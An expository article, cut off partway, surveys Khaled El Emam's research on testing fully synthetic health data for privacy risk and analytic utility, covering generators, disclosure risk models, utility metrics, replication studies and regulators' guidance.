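# Khaled El Emam's research on measuring the privacy and utility of synthetic data

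## Synthetic data and why El Emam says its privacy must be tested

Synthetic data consists of artificial records generated by a statistical or machine-learning model fitted to real ones. A hospital can fit such a model to its discharge records and use it to produce a table of patients who never existed. The table has the same columns as the original and, if the model is good, much the same averages and relationships, so if smokers had lighter babies in the real records, they also have lighter babies in the synthetic ones. The fitted model is called the generator, and the real records used to fit it are the training data. Some synthetic datasets keep part of the original, such as the true reason for each admission, and replace the rest. Khaled El Emam's research concerns fully synthetic datasets, in which every value comes from the generator and no record corresponds to one particular patient.

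El Emam is an engineer by training. He holds a Canada Research Chair in medical artificial intelligence at the University of Ottawa and directs the Electronic Health Information Laboratory at the research institute of CHEO, Ottawa's children's hospital. He has spent most of his career working on ways to let researchers use health data without exposing patients. He argues that synthetic data can protect people well, but that only a test can show whether a given dataset does.

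Health researchers want synthetic data because real patient data is hard to get. *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data* (Pilgram, Ko and colleagues, 2025), a review that El Emam co-wrote, lists the success rates that five earlier studies reported for attempts to get patient-level data from researchers who had published their work: 58, 46, 25, 14 and 0 percent. In *Real or fake?*, a podcast episode from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, El Emam blames over-cautious readings of privacy law more than the law itself.

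The older remedy is anonymization, which alters the data, for example by removing names and turning exact ages into age bands, so that nobody can be identified. Attackers have repeatedly identified people anyway. In *Evaluating Identity Disclosure Risk in Fully Synthetic Health Data*, El Emam, Mosquera and Bass (2020) cite an attack on hospital discharge records from Washington State that tried to match 81 people and produced eight verified, correct matches. On the podcast El Emam said that the older methods had worked quite well historically, but that such attacks had eroded the trust of regulators and the public. The older methods also take expertise that few organisations have, whereas synthesis is largely automatic. He added that synthetic data had no "negative narrative" around it, but that reputation is not evidence that it protects people's privacy.

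### How a generator makes a patient

The method in the 2020 paper is sequential tree synthesis. With three variables in the order sex, age, diagnosis, the software first draws a column of synthetic sexes in the proportions of the real data. It then fits a decision tree to the real records to predict age from sex. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort records into groups of fairly similar ones, called leaves. Each synthetic person goes down the tree to a leaf and receives an age sampled from it. A second tree, also fitted to the real records, predicts diagnosis from sex and age together. A synthetic woman of 62, for example, goes down this tree and receives a diagnosis sampled from her leaf. With more variables the procedure continues, each new tree using all the earlier columns, and the trees together form the generator.

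The values in a leaf come from real patients, so privacy depends on how many patients the leaf contains. Synthetic data generated from a leaf with two hundred women in their sixties reveals something about that group, but if the leaf contains only one woman, the data reveals her diagnosis.

Another type of generator, the Bayesian network, maps which variables depend directly on which others, then samples each variable from its probabilities given the ones it depends on. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. One produces fake records, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, until it can no longer do so reliably. El Emam wants every generator paired with an evaluator. In *The case for synthetic data*, an interview with Health Data Research Network Canada, he described a loop in which the evaluator compares synthetic with real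 data, scores the result for usefulness and privacy, and feeds the score back to tune the generator.

### What an adversary could learn

Suppose a clinic fits a generator to a large set of records and publishes only the synthetic records. Here are a few invented rows.

| Person | Dataset | Age | Sex | Town | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Training | 34 | F | Milltown | Asthma |
| Bea | Training | 37 | F | Milltown | Asthma |
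| Carl | Training | 81 | M | Harbour | HIV |
| Dora | Holdout | 35 | F | Milltown | Asthma |
| nobody | Synthetic | 36 | F | Milltown | Asthma |
| nobody | Synthetic | 81 | M | Harbour | HIV |

Age, sex and town are quasi-identifiers, variables that an adversary may already know about a person through acquaintance or from a public register. Carl's neighbour knows all three. If Carl is the only 81-year-old man in Harbour, the neighbour can match him to the last row. This is identity disclosure, the correct assignment of a real person's identity to a record. If the neighbour then infers that Carl has HIV, that is attribute disclosure. Membership disclosure requires only the inference that Carl's record was in the training data, but it can still do harm. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, a set of slides from El Emam's laboratory, Pilgram gives the example of a dataset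 that covers only people with HIV, where being in the data reveals the diagnosis.

Dora's record is in the holdout data, real records that the evaluator keeps back for comparison, so the generator was not trained on it. An adversary who studies the first synthetic row might correctly guess that Dora has asthma, but only from a pattern among women of her age in Milltown. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission describes a test based on this comparison in an annex to its official *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024). The evaluator runs the same attack on the training records and the holdout records, and any extra success on the training records measures the leak.

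Evaluators commonly score attacks with the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If an attack names ten people as members of the training data and is right about eight, its precision is 0.8. If there were sixteen members to find, it found half, so its recall is 0.5. Its F1 is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. Another common score, the AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

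### "No real people, so no risk"

Each row of a partially synthetic dataset began as a real person's record, but the rows of a fully synthetic dataset belong to nobody. The generator made up the last row of the table, for example, so it isn't Carl's record. Researchers had argued in several earlier papers that nobody can therefore match fully synthetic rows to people, and that the data carries no risk of identity disclosure. El Emam and his co-authors disputed this argument in 2020.

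If a synthetic row has Carl's values, it identifies him to his neighbour just as the original record would, even though a model generated it. El Emam and colleagues explain that this can happen through overfitting, when a model learns the peculiarities of its training records along with the patterns that would hold for new patients. The leaf with one woman in it is a small example. An overfitted generator can reproduce a real record fully or partially. For instance, it may return Carl's age, town and diagnosis but get his sex wrong. El Emam and colleagues wrote that even a partial match of this kind may be an unacceptable risk. Somebody therefore has to measure how much information about real people remains in data labelled "synthetic".

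Researchers outside his group agree. *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?* rejects the argument that synthetic data is private because it contains no real records, since a generator may at worst produce near copies of its training data and may also leak information in much subtler ways.

El Emam's public statements are a little less precise than the paper. On the Ontario podcast he told the commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, that no synthetic record "will have or could have" the same values on every attribute as a real one. That is an overstatement, because a table with only a few columns can easily repeat a real row, and his own 2020 argument depends on that possibility. When Kosseim restated the point, he agreed and added, "But also this can be tested." If the risk turns out high, he said, the custodian can generate the data again. He was more careful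 in an interview with HDRN Canada, where he said synthetic data "can have good privacy properties" because its records do not map one-to-one to real ones. He also said that generators cannot guarantee a low risk every time, but evaluators can quantify it "reasonably well". In a later talk in Seoul, *A Gentle Introduction to Synthetic Data Generation*, El Emam (2025) said that studies do not always assess privacy and that regulators do not regard synthetic data as inherently free of risk.

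In 2020, El Emam and his co-authors measured the privacy risks of two synthetic datasets and found them well under a commonly used limit. They took this as support for the view that identity risks in fully synthetic data are low. But he disagrees with people who treat low risk as no risk or think the testing can be skipped.

Others doubt that the check can give custodians what they want from it. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, a 2026 paper on cardiology, argues that no robust, objective method exists for deciding whether a synthetic dataset differs enough from the original to count as truly anonymous. The paper still recommends simulated attacks for membership and attribute disclosure, which is close to El Emam's programme. The disagreement is mostly about what a custodian can claim from a good result. A simulated attack yields an estimate for one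 kind of adversary with certain knowledge, but a certificate of anonymity would have to cover all the others too.

A privacy test can miss substantial risks, depending on which adversary it assumes. El Emam's 2020 study assumed that the custodian releases the synthetic data but keeps the generator. In *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) criticize research and regulation for mostly judging anonymity one dataset at a time, even though a released generator can also expose the people whose data trained it.

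El Emam has had commercial interests in both generating synthetic data and testing it. Kosseim introduced him as chief executive of Replica Analytics, which made software for generating synthetic data. The podcast's page lists him as the company's general manager and calls it "an Aetion company", after the health-analytics firm. More recently, his laboratory has spun off Woodway Assurance, which offers automated risk assessments of anonymized and synthetic data. Woodway would benefit from a rule that custodians must test their data. That is a reason to look for support from people with no stake in the answer, though it doesn't weaken the argument about overfitting.

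### Who tests, and what regulators ask

Some of that support comes from *A Scoping Review of Privacy and Utility Metrics in Medical Synthetic Data*, later published in *npj Digital Medicine* (2025), in which Kaabachi, Despraz and colleagues, a Swiss and German team, examined 73 studies that appeared between January 2018 and July 2024. Privacy was at least part of the purpose in 67 of the studies, but only 31 of those (46 percent) evaluated it, while 70 of the 73 evaluated usefulness. Most of the studies assumed the synthetic data was private and used it as generated.

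The studies that did check privacy did not always check it well. Most relied on similarity, meaning how close the synthetic records are to the real ones. Kaabachi and colleagues consider this inadequate because an attack can succeed on data that looks dissimilar, and because publishing the similarity figures can help an attacker reconstruct records. El Emam suggests in his slides that many authors may have chosen not to measure privacy because there was no agreement on how to do it. In 2025, his laboratory led an expert consensus to try to establish that agreement.

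If synthetic data counts as non-personal, it falls outside privacy law, and a custodian can share it with few obligations. El Emam complained on the podcast that privacy laws recognise only two conditions, identifiable and not identifiable, whereas in practice identifiability is a matter of degree and somebody has to choose a threshold. He asked regulators for guidance because "uncertainty creates paralysis". Pilgram and colleagues found that three regulators had since published guidelines on synthetic data.

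The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), came first. In *Privacy enhancing technologies* (2023), it said that whether synthetic data is anonymous depends on whether someone can infer from it the personal information behind it. The more closely synthetic data imitates the original, the more useful it is and the more likely it is to reveal somebody. People like Carl, with unusual combinations of values, need special care, and the ICO suggests leaving them out or using differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one person's record can change the output. It concedes that this will not always work, because fraud detection, for example, depends on the unusual cases, and there may be no acceptable balance between usefulness and privacy. CPRD (2023), a British service that supplies family doctors' records for research, starts from a stricter presumption.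 It published a legal analysis under which synthetic data made from personal data remains personal data unless somebody can demonstrate with confidence that it has been effectively anonymized.

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) called synthetic data "not inherently risk-free" in its *Proposed Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* of July 2024, and kept the phrase in the July 2026 revision. It tells organisations to set an acceptable level of risk before generating data, to test the output with simulated attacks, and to generate again from coarser or noisier data if the risk is too high. These steps resemble El Emam's loop because the guide draws on his work. The commission thanks him as a contributor, adapts a diagram from his book, and uses the measure from his 2022 study of membership disclosure in one of the annexes. A co-author of the review by Pilgram and colleagues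 also works at the commission. Because of these ties, Singapore's agreement with El Emam is weaker evidence than Britain's.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission issued its guidelines in 2024. In the translation Pilgram gives, fully synthetic data may be anonymous or only pseudonymous "depending on the level of safety established". The Korean procedure is the most concrete of the three. A panel of at least three experts judges whether the custodian did the synthesis properly and whether the result counts as non-personal. It is a little unclear how binding this is, because in the slides' translation of one passage the data "must" undergo safety verification, while the published review describes the evaluation as recommended.

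All three regulators want a test, but none has settled what counts as passing. The Korean guidelines go furthest, giving a preferred limit for one example measure, but they also call for more research. PDPC cites the 0.09 threshold (roughly one chance in eleven) that the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada use when they publish anonymized clinical data, but warns that the calculation for synthetic data is very different.

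## Experiments on whether synthetic data gives useful results

Besides protecting privacy, synthetic data has to give roughly the same answers as the real records, which researchers call utility. Broad utility is the overall similarity between the real and synthetic distributions, and narrow utility is how well a particular analysis works on the synthetic data, such as a model that predicts which patients will die. *Utility of Synthetic Data* (2021), a review of the measures in the software package synthpop, also uses the names "general" and "specific" utility.

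People who analyse data care about narrow utility. But a custodian usually has to release the data before knowing how anyone will use it, so the custodian measures broad utility and hopes that it predicts narrow utility. Even very high utility isn't enough to justify a release, because higher utility tends to mean less privacy.

### Seven ways to check

El Emam (2020) collected the available methods in *Seven Ways to Evaluate the Utility of Synthetic Data*, a four-page article in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*. OpenMined's *Is My Fake Data Real Enough?* summarises them as replication of studies, expert judgement, structural similarity, general statistical measures, tests of bias and stability, comparison with public results, and comparison with other privacy technologies. Some also appear with numerical examples in *Evaluating Synthetic Data Utility*, a chapter from an O'Reilly book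 that El Emam co-wrote.

The most direct test is replication, in which an analyst runs the same analysis on the real and synthetic data and compares the answers. The O'Reilly chapter gives an example with 48,842 census records, using a decision tree to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The synthetic data produced exactly the same tree as the real data. This is good evidence that the synthetic data works for this analysis, but weak evidence that it works for others. Replication also requires somebody to analyse the real data first.

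Experts can be shown real and synthetic records mixed together and try to tell them apart. A doctor will notice a record that makes no clinical sense, but can't tell from individual records that the dataset has too many smokers. Structural similarity is a much weaker requirement, met when the synthetic table has the same column names, variable types and file format as the original. An analyst can then write code using the synthetic table and send it to the data custodian to run on the real one. The synthetic values don't need to be very accurate for this, and a matching structure isn't evidence that they are.

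General statistical measures compare the distributions of the real and synthetic data. For two clinical trials, the O'Reilly chapter reports a median difference of 0.03 between the real and synthetic correlations. Models that predicted each variable from all the others were almost equally accurate on both kinds of data. El Emam and his co-authors also trained a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones, and scored the result from 0 (it cannot tell them apart) to 0.25 (it always can). They wanted a score of at most 0.05, or at worst 0.1. Both trials scored close to 0.1, so data that looked excellent on the first two measures was borderline on this one. A score of 0 is not ideal either, because a generator that copied its training data would get it.

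Generation is random, so two runs of one generator give different tables. A test of bias and stability generates several tables and checks how much their scores vary. If the scores vary widely, any one table may be poor by chance, although a stable generator can make the same mistake every time. People with no access to the real data can compare the synthetic data with published reports on a similar population. This catches large errors, but only in the published figures. Comparing synthesis with other privacy technologies, such as anonymization, can show which loses less information for a given level of protection, though even the better one may be too poor to use.

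### Which broad measure to trust

Custodians had many general measures to choose from, but little evidence that a good score meant good results in an actual analysis. El Emam and three co-authors looked for that evidence in *Utility Metrics for Evaluating Synthetic Health Data Generation Methods* (2022). They fitted three generators to each of 30 health datasets of 87 to 44,842 patients: sequential trees, a Bayesian network and a GAN. Each fitted generator produced 20 synthetic datasets, which the team scored on six general measures. They averaged the scores, so the results describe a generator's typical output and not the single dataset that a custodian might publish.

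For narrow utility they used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome such as death from several variables. They built a model on each real dataset and each synthetic one, then compared the models' accuracy using the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which focuses on how well a model finds the positive cases. The best generator is the one with the smallest difference in accuracy between the real and synthetic models.

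The team then used the Page test to check whether each broad measure ranked the three generators correctly. For each dataset, the test multiplies the true rank of the generator predicted to come first by 1, the second by 2 and the third by 3, then adds the results. A perfect prediction gives 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, swapping two neighbours gives 13, and a complete reversal gives 10. Random orderings average 12. The test statistic, L, is the total over all 30 datasets, so it averages 360 by chance and reaches 420 if every ranking is right.

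| Broad measure | How it compares real and synthetic data | L (AUROC) | L (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger distance | Distance between two fitted distributions | 398 | 409 |
| Cluster analysis | Groups the pooled records and checks the share of real ones in each group | 396 | 405 |
| Prediction mean squared error | A classifier tries to tell real from synthetic in new records | 396 | 397 |
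| Wasserstein distance | Effort needed to turn one distribution into the other | 392 | 403 |
| Propensity mean squared error | The same classifier idea, scored on its own training records | 390 | 394 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Similarity of records within and between the two datasets | 384 | 392 |

All six results were statistically significant, so broad utility gives some information about narrow utility. The Hellinger distance scored highest on both counts, by a small margin. Its two-point lead over cluster analysis on AUROC equals two fewer swaps of neighbouring ranks across 30 datasets. A ranking that combined five of the measures scored about as well, with 400 and 408.

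The top-ranked metric also changed when the study design changed. In the version submitted in December 2021, which used 28 datasets and no Bayesian network, El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues recommended propensity mean squared error. That metric ranked fifth of six in the published version.

Choosing three very different generators probably made the ranking easier. El Emam and his co-authors picked them partly because they expected large differences in utility, and their Bayesian network used differential privacy, which adds noise that tends to reduce accuracy. If one generator were clearly the worst on every dataset, a measure that always ranked it last and ordered the other two at random would average 13.5 per dataset, or 405 in all. None of the six measures scored that high on AUROC. The AUROC result therefore doesn't show that the Hellinger distance can pick the better of two good generators,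 and El Emam says the study did not test its use for tuning a single generator. *A method for generating synthetic longitudinal health data*, a later paper from his laboratory, somewhat overstates the evidence when it calls the distance "highly predictive" of utility for logistic regression.

The study also used only logistic regression, and the team measured each model's accuracy on the same kind of data, synthetic or real, that they had used to build it. A synthetic-data model and a real-data model can be equally accurate by this measure while relying on different variables.

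### How the Hellinger distance works

The Hellinger distance ranges from 0, when two distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. To apply it to a whole table, El Emam's team first described each dataset with a Gaussian copula, which converts every variable to the same bell-shaped distribution so that correlations can describe how the variables are related.

Take two variables, say age and blood pressure, with correlation r in the real data and s in the synthetic data. If nothing else differs, the standard formula for the distance H between two normal distributions becomes

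H² = 1 − [(1 − r²)(1 − s²)]^(1/4) / [1 − ((r + s)/2)²]^(1/2)

With a real correlation of 0.8 and a synthetic one of 0.5, the fraction is 0.721 / 0.760, or about 0.949. H² is then 0.051 and the distance about 0.23. If the generator loses the relationship completely, so that s is 0, the distance rises to about 0.39.

The distance also grows with the number of variables. Ten separate pairs, each with the same error of a 0.8 correlation against 0.5, give a distance of about 0.64. A custodian can therefore use the distance to compare generators on one dataset, but a score of 0.3 means something different for a table of five columns than for one of fifty. Because the copula keeps only one correlation for each pair of variables, it can also miss a U-shaped relationship, such as very thin and very heavy patients both doing badly.

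### Repeating analyses on synthetic patients

Two papers in 2021 tested narrow utility by repeating analyses of real patient data on synthetic data. *Can synthetic data be a proxy for real clinical trial data?* (Azizi, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), with El Emam as senior author, used data on the patients in the control arm of a colon cancer trial. A published analysis of these 1,543 patients had found that those who arrived with a blocked bowel did worse afterwards. The team generated a synthetic version of the data with sequential trees and ran the same code on it.

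In the real data, patients with a blocked bowel died at 1.56 times the rate of the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.11 to 2.20. In the synthetic data the ratio was 2.03, with an interval from 1.44 to 2.87. The two intervals overlap from 1.44 to 2.20, which is 70 percent of the real interval and 53 percent of the synthetic one. The average of these percentages, 61 percent, is called the confidence interval overlap. For survival without a recurrence, the ratios were closer, at 1.51 in the real data and 1.63 in the synthetic data, and the overlap was 86 percent.

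Azizi and colleagues concluded that synthetic data could be a reasonable proxy for real trial data. The effect had the same direction in the synthetic data, but its size changed a good deal, from a 56 percent higher death rate to a 103 percent higher one. The abstract also reports an overlap above 50 percent for every pairwise relationship, but the results section describes one, between race and recurrence-free survival, whose intervals do not overlap at all. The team attributes this to the randomness of synthesis and notes that the relationship is weak in both datasets.

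El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the utility of synthetic COVID-19 case data*, used data on far more people but with fewer variables. They synthesized six facts about each of 90,514 Ontario COVID-19 cases, including age group, health region and whether the patient died, then added figures about each region. A model built to predict death reached an AUROC of 0.945 on the real data and 0.940 on the synthetic data, and the same four predictors ranked highest in both, with age first. Because the generator and the prediction model both used decision trees, the team worried that the model might be unusually good at finding patterns created by a tree, so they also built logistic regression models.

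The confidence intervals for the COVID-19 model's AUROC overlapped by only 45 percent, although the two values are almost the same. In the colon cancer study, the overlap was 61 percent for two rather different estimates. This happens because large datasets give narrow intervals, so even a trivial difference between estimates greatly reduces the overlap, while the wide intervals of a small study overlap easily. El Emam and colleagues proposed 37.5 percent as the minimum acceptable overlap, but a single cut-off is hard to defend across studies of such different sizes.

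Replica Analytics, the company El Emam co-founded, helped fund the colon cancer study and the 2022 comparison of measures, and some of its employees were co-authors.

### Why analysts should combine ten datasets

Both 2021 studies analysed a synthetic dataset as if it were real, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Chance variation enters twice, first when the real patients are randomly sampled from a population and again when the synthetic patients are randomly sampled from a model of those patients. Ordinary statistical software accounts for only one of these sources of variation.

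Statisticians adapted a correction from methods for filling in missing values. The analyst fits the same model to m synthetic datasets, averages the m estimates and their variances, and multiplies the average variance by (k/n + 1/m), where k is the number of records in each synthetic dataset and n is the number in the real one. With one dataset of the original size, the multiplier is 2, so the confidence interval becomes 1.41 times as wide. With ten, the multiplier is 1.1, and the interval is about 5 percent wider than an uncorrected one. If the two rounds of variation are equally large, an uncorrected 95 percent interval from one dataset contains the true value only about 83 percent of the time.

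El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data*, tested the correction on the colon cancer trial, the Canadian Community Health Survey and a Danish register of colorectal cancer. They treated each dataset as a whole population, so they knew the true answers, which researchers don't know in an ordinary replication. They then drew 1,000 samples from each population. Each survey sample had 903 people, enough to detect a link between sex and heart health 80 percent of the time. They fitted sequential trees and a GAN to every sample and generated 20 synthetic datasets from each.

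When sequential trees generated the data and at least ten synthetic datasets were combined, the corrected confidence intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time, the estimates had almost no bias, and the chance of detecting the effect stayed near 80 percent. Uncorrected results from a single dataset did badly, and El Emam and colleagues warn that such results can be misleading.

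This is a problem for the colon cancer study's method but not for its main conclusion. Applying the correction for a single dataset widens the synthetic interval for deaths to roughly 1.25 to 3.3, which is still above 1. Azizi and colleagues also noticed that their synthetic intervals were generally narrower than the real ones, and suggested that the generator had captured the signal with less noise. But synthetic patients can't contain more information about a disease than the real patients they were generated from, so intervals that are narrower for this reason understate the uncertainty.

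It hardly helps to generate more synthetic patients than the original study had, because the extra patients add no new information. An uncorrected analysis of ten times as many patients still gives a confidence interval about a third as wide. With the correction, making each of ten datasets ten times larger narrows the interval by only about 4 percent. El Emam and colleagues also found only a marginal benefit.

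The GAN did well on the Danish register but had high bias and low power on the other two datasets. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the team's own sequential software handled missing values more completely, they tuned the GAN only a little, and they acknowledge having worked more with sequential synthesis. They advise custodians to publish ten synthetic datasets of the original size and withhold the generator, since releasing it may create further privacy risks.

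### The 2025 studies

Pilgram and El Emam (2025) drew general advice from this experience in *Practical Applications of Synthetic Data Generation*, a paper for a Statistics Canada symposium. They call ten combined datasets "necessary" for estimating an effect and its confidence interval. For prediction, they recommend building the model on synthetic data and testing it on real holdout data, which is a harder test than the one in the COVID-19 study. If the model does badly, the analyst should build another on the real training data. If that one does well, the problem is the generator. If it also does badly, the original data was not suitable for the task.

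They also report that no type of generator is best on every dataset. In an earlier study of eight breast cancer trials, the laboratory found that the ranking of three generators changed from trial to trial, although sequential trees reliably reproduced the original conclusions. Pilgram and El Emam now name cluster analysis and a propensity measure, as well as the Hellinger distance, as particularly effective broad measures. This advice is less restrictive than in 2022, and it fits the small differences between measures in the Page test better than naming a single best one.

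A larger experiment followed in October, when Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) asked in *Should we synthesize more than we need* whether a custodian should synthesize a whole database or only the columns a researcher wants. They ran seven generators on 6,354 versions of 12 medical datasets. Each version had the columns needed for one task and up to 120 others. The extra columns made little difference, so a custodian can synthesize the whole database once.

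The experiment gives less support for broad measures. As columns were added, two generators produced data that was slightly less similar to the real data overall but not significantly worse for prediction. For a third generator, a normalizing flow, AUROC fell by about 0.05 over 120 extra columns, but cluster analysis, which ranked second in the 2022 study, detected no significant change. The effects were small, and the 2022 study had compared different generators, not one generator under different conditions. Still, a custodian who relied on cluster analysis alone would have missed the one clear decline in predictive accuracy. Pilgram and colleagues also report that synthetic data typically did better at prediction than at reproducing effect estimates.

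El Emam has also tried adding synthetic patients to trials that recruit too few real ones. According to the CHEO Research Institute's *Synthetic data could offer solutions for struggling clinical trials*, his team tested this on nine completed trials. In the published study, the team concludes that sequential synthesis could simulate the full dataset for a trial with as few as 60 percent of its planned patients, but calls for more studies. The 2024 findings on extra patients are a reason for caution, because the generator has no data from the people the trial never recruited.

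Much of this evidence comes from one group. In *Synthetic health data in Canada*, Maleki Golandouz and Lix (2026) found 12 publications that generated synthetic data from Canadian health records, and El Emam is the first author of four. Some researchers elsewhere are more cautious about their own results. *Generating high-fidelity synthetic time-to-event datasets to improve data transparency and accessibility* describes synthetic cancer survival data that gives predictions consistent with those from the real data, but advises against using it as a substitute.

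In 2021, Azizi and colleagues suggested a compromise in which researchers would develop their analysis on synthetic data, then send the code to a server where the custodian would run it on the real records and return the results. Azizi and colleagues expected this step to become less necessary as more uses of synthetic data succeeded. The GAN's failures in 2024 are a good reason to keep the step for now, especially when a treatment decision depends on the size of an effect.

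## Measuring whether synthetic data reveals identity or membership

El Emam's advice to publish ten synthetic datasets is sound only if they do not expose the patients whose data was used to generate them. He and his co-authors have developed two tests of this risk. The 2020 test estimates how often an adversary could link a synthetic record to a named person and learn something true about that person. The 2022 test estimates how well an adversary could tell whose records were in the training data. In both tests, the adversary has the synthetic data but not the generator.

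### When a match counts as a disclosure

El Emam and colleagues explain the 2020 model with an invented population of eight people, five of whom are in the real sample. A generator produces five synthetic records from that sample. Origin is the quasi-identifier and income is the sensitive fact.

| Origin | People in population | Real incomes in sample | Synthetic incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 3 | $100k | $115k, $120k |
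| North African | 1 | $95k | $100k |
| European | 1 | $70k | $110k |
| Hispanic | 3 | $130k, $65k | $65k |

The population has only one North African and one European, so an adversary can match each of those synthetic records to a single person. The North African's synthetic income is nearly right, but the European's is $40,000 too high, so the adversary learns something true only about the North African. El Emam and colleagues count a disclosure only when the adversary both matches a record to a person and learns something true about that person. They call this meaningful identity disclosure.

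The adversary can search in either direction. Somebody who knows Hans, the only European, can look for him in the synthetic data, though he may not have been in the sample at all. Alternatively, the adversary can pick the European record and look for its owner in a population register, where Hans is certain to appear. The custodian can't know which attack to expect, so the model calculates both and keeps the higher score. Before any corrections, the scores are

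population to sample: (1/N) × the sum of I/f

sample to population: (1/n) × the sum of I/F

N is the size of the population and n is the size of the sample. The sums run over the real records. For each real record, f is the number of people in the sample who share its quasi-identifiers, and F is the number in the population who do. The indicator I is 1 if at least one synthetic record matches and 0 if none does. It shows only whether a match exists because a fully synthetic record has no true counterpart.

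All four origins appear in the synthetic data, so I is always 1. The first score is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½)/8 = 0.5, and the second is (1 + 1 + ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓)/5 = 0.6. Excluding the European record because its income is wrong lowers the second score to 0.4.

Next, the model allows for failed attacks. Health records contain errors, in 4.26 percent of values on average, and an earlier review had found that attackers could verify only 23 percent of their suspected matches. With k quasi-identifiers, this gives

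λ = 0.23 × (1 − 0.0426)^k

For nine quasi-identifiers, λ is about 0.16. El Emam and colleagues worried that multiplying by λ would reduce the risk estimate too much, so they multiplied by the midpoint between λ and 1, which is 0.58. The full model draws a separate λ for each record to reflect the uncertainty in both percentages, but the multiplier is always at least one half.

The last part of the model tests whether the adversary has learned something new. For a category such as a diagnosis, the synthetic value must equal the real one, and the real one must be fairly unusual. If p is the share of patients with that value, the rule is 1 − p > √(p(1 − p)), which is true whenever p is below one half. A correct guess of a diagnosis that 60 percent of patients share therefore doesn't count as learning something new, even though a patient might still object to it.

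For a number such as income, the rule is

p × |real value − synthetic value| < 1.48 × MAD

Here p is the share of patients with similar values, and MAD is the median distance of all the values from their median. The rule is very cautious because the rarer the value, the larger the error that still counts as learning. In the toy sample the right-hand side is $37,000, so even the European's income would count as learned, unless all five incomes fell into one group.

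A record counts as a disclosure if the adversary learns at least a chosen percentage of its sensitive variables, which El Emam and colleagues set at 5 percent. They assume the adversary may ignore some quasi-identifiers or group ages into bands, so they try every combination and report the highest risk.

### Results for hospital and COVID-19 records

The team used sequential trees to synthesize 64,490 hospital discharges from Washington State and 20,045 Canadian COVID-19 cases. Each dataset was a random sample from a larger one, which served as the population.

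| Dataset | Risk in real data | Risk in synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Washington hospital discharges | 0.098 | 0.0197 |
| Canadian COVID-19 cases | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

Both synthetic datasets scored well below the 0.09 threshold, with about a fifth and a quarter, respectively, of the risk in the corresponding real data. The correction for failed attacks doesn't explain these low scores, because removing it would at most double them, to about 0.04 and 0.02. But the real COVID-19 records were also below the threshold, so the drop from the real score is more informative than a score under 0.09, which isn't by itself evidence that synthesis protected anybody.

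El Emam and colleagues checked the model against the real attack on Washington's data, which had produced 8 verified matches for 81 people, a rate of 0.099 compared with the model's 0.098. In that attack, described in *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, Sweeney (2013) used newspaper stories about people in hospital and matched 35 of the 81 cases to exactly one record. A reporter then contacted patients and verified 8 of the 35 matches, or 23 percent. The model assumes the same verification rate, so the comparison is not fully independent and the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Patients whom the reporter could not reach may also have been matched correctly, so the true success rate could be anywhere between 10 and 43 percent.

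The 2020 study tested one type of generator on two datasets. *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2022) applied the risk model to five GANs, using records of 188,743 patients from the University of Washington's hospitals in Seattle and 20,499 COVID-19 patients from Vanderbilt University's medical centre in Tennessee. The highest average risk was 0.015, again far below 0.09. EMR-WGAN had the highest risk on all four privacy measures, but it was also the best GAN on most measures of utility.

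The comparison with the real records is less reassuring. For the result above, Yan and colleagues counted a disclosure only if the adversary learned at least 1 percent of the sensitive attributes, or about 26 facts. The preprint also reports results with a lower limit of 0.1 percent. With that limit, EMR-WGAN scored up to 0.025 on the Vanderbilt data, compared with 0.043 for the real records. On the Seattle data it scored about 0.0036, compared with 0.0040 for the real records. All these scores, including those for the real records, are under the threshold, yet in Seattle EMR-WGAN removed only about a tenth of the risk. Sequential trees had removed about four fifths of the risk in the Washington State data, though the two studies used different data and limits.

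El Emam and colleagues said that their model covered only cross-sectional data, with no history of events over time. *CEHR-GPT* (2024), by other researchers, later applied it to a generator of patient timelines, using 2.3 million patients from a population of 3.7 million.

Yan and colleagues also found that GANs that ranked high on identity risk tended to rank high on membership risk, with a correlation of 0.88. This makes sense because a synthetic record that closely resembles a real one helps both attacks. Pilgram and the other experts in the 2025 consensus later advised against the similarity measures that evaluators commonly use for identity disclosure, and emphasized membership and attribute disclosure.

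### How to simulate a membership attack

Membership disclosure is already the most commonly tested privacy risk for some kinds of generator. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) reviewed four prominent generators of patient records and found that membership disclosure was the only privacy risk that the developers of all four had assessed. The usual test is the partitioning method, which *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data* (El Emam, Mosquera and Fang, 2022) examined and corrected.

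The custodian generates synthetic data from the training data, then simulates an adversary's attack using a set of complete records, some from the training data and some from the holdout data. For each of these records, software finds the synthetic record that differs from it on the fewest variables. If the two differ on five variables or fewer, the threshold used in this study, the custodian classifies the record as part of the training data. The custodian then scores these classifications with F1.

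Researchers had usually made half of the targets in their tests members of the training data, which a real adversary cannot arrange. If n of the N people in a population are in the training data, an adversary who chooses targets at random should expect a share of n/N to be members. El Emam and colleagues argue that the custodian should use the same share in its tests.

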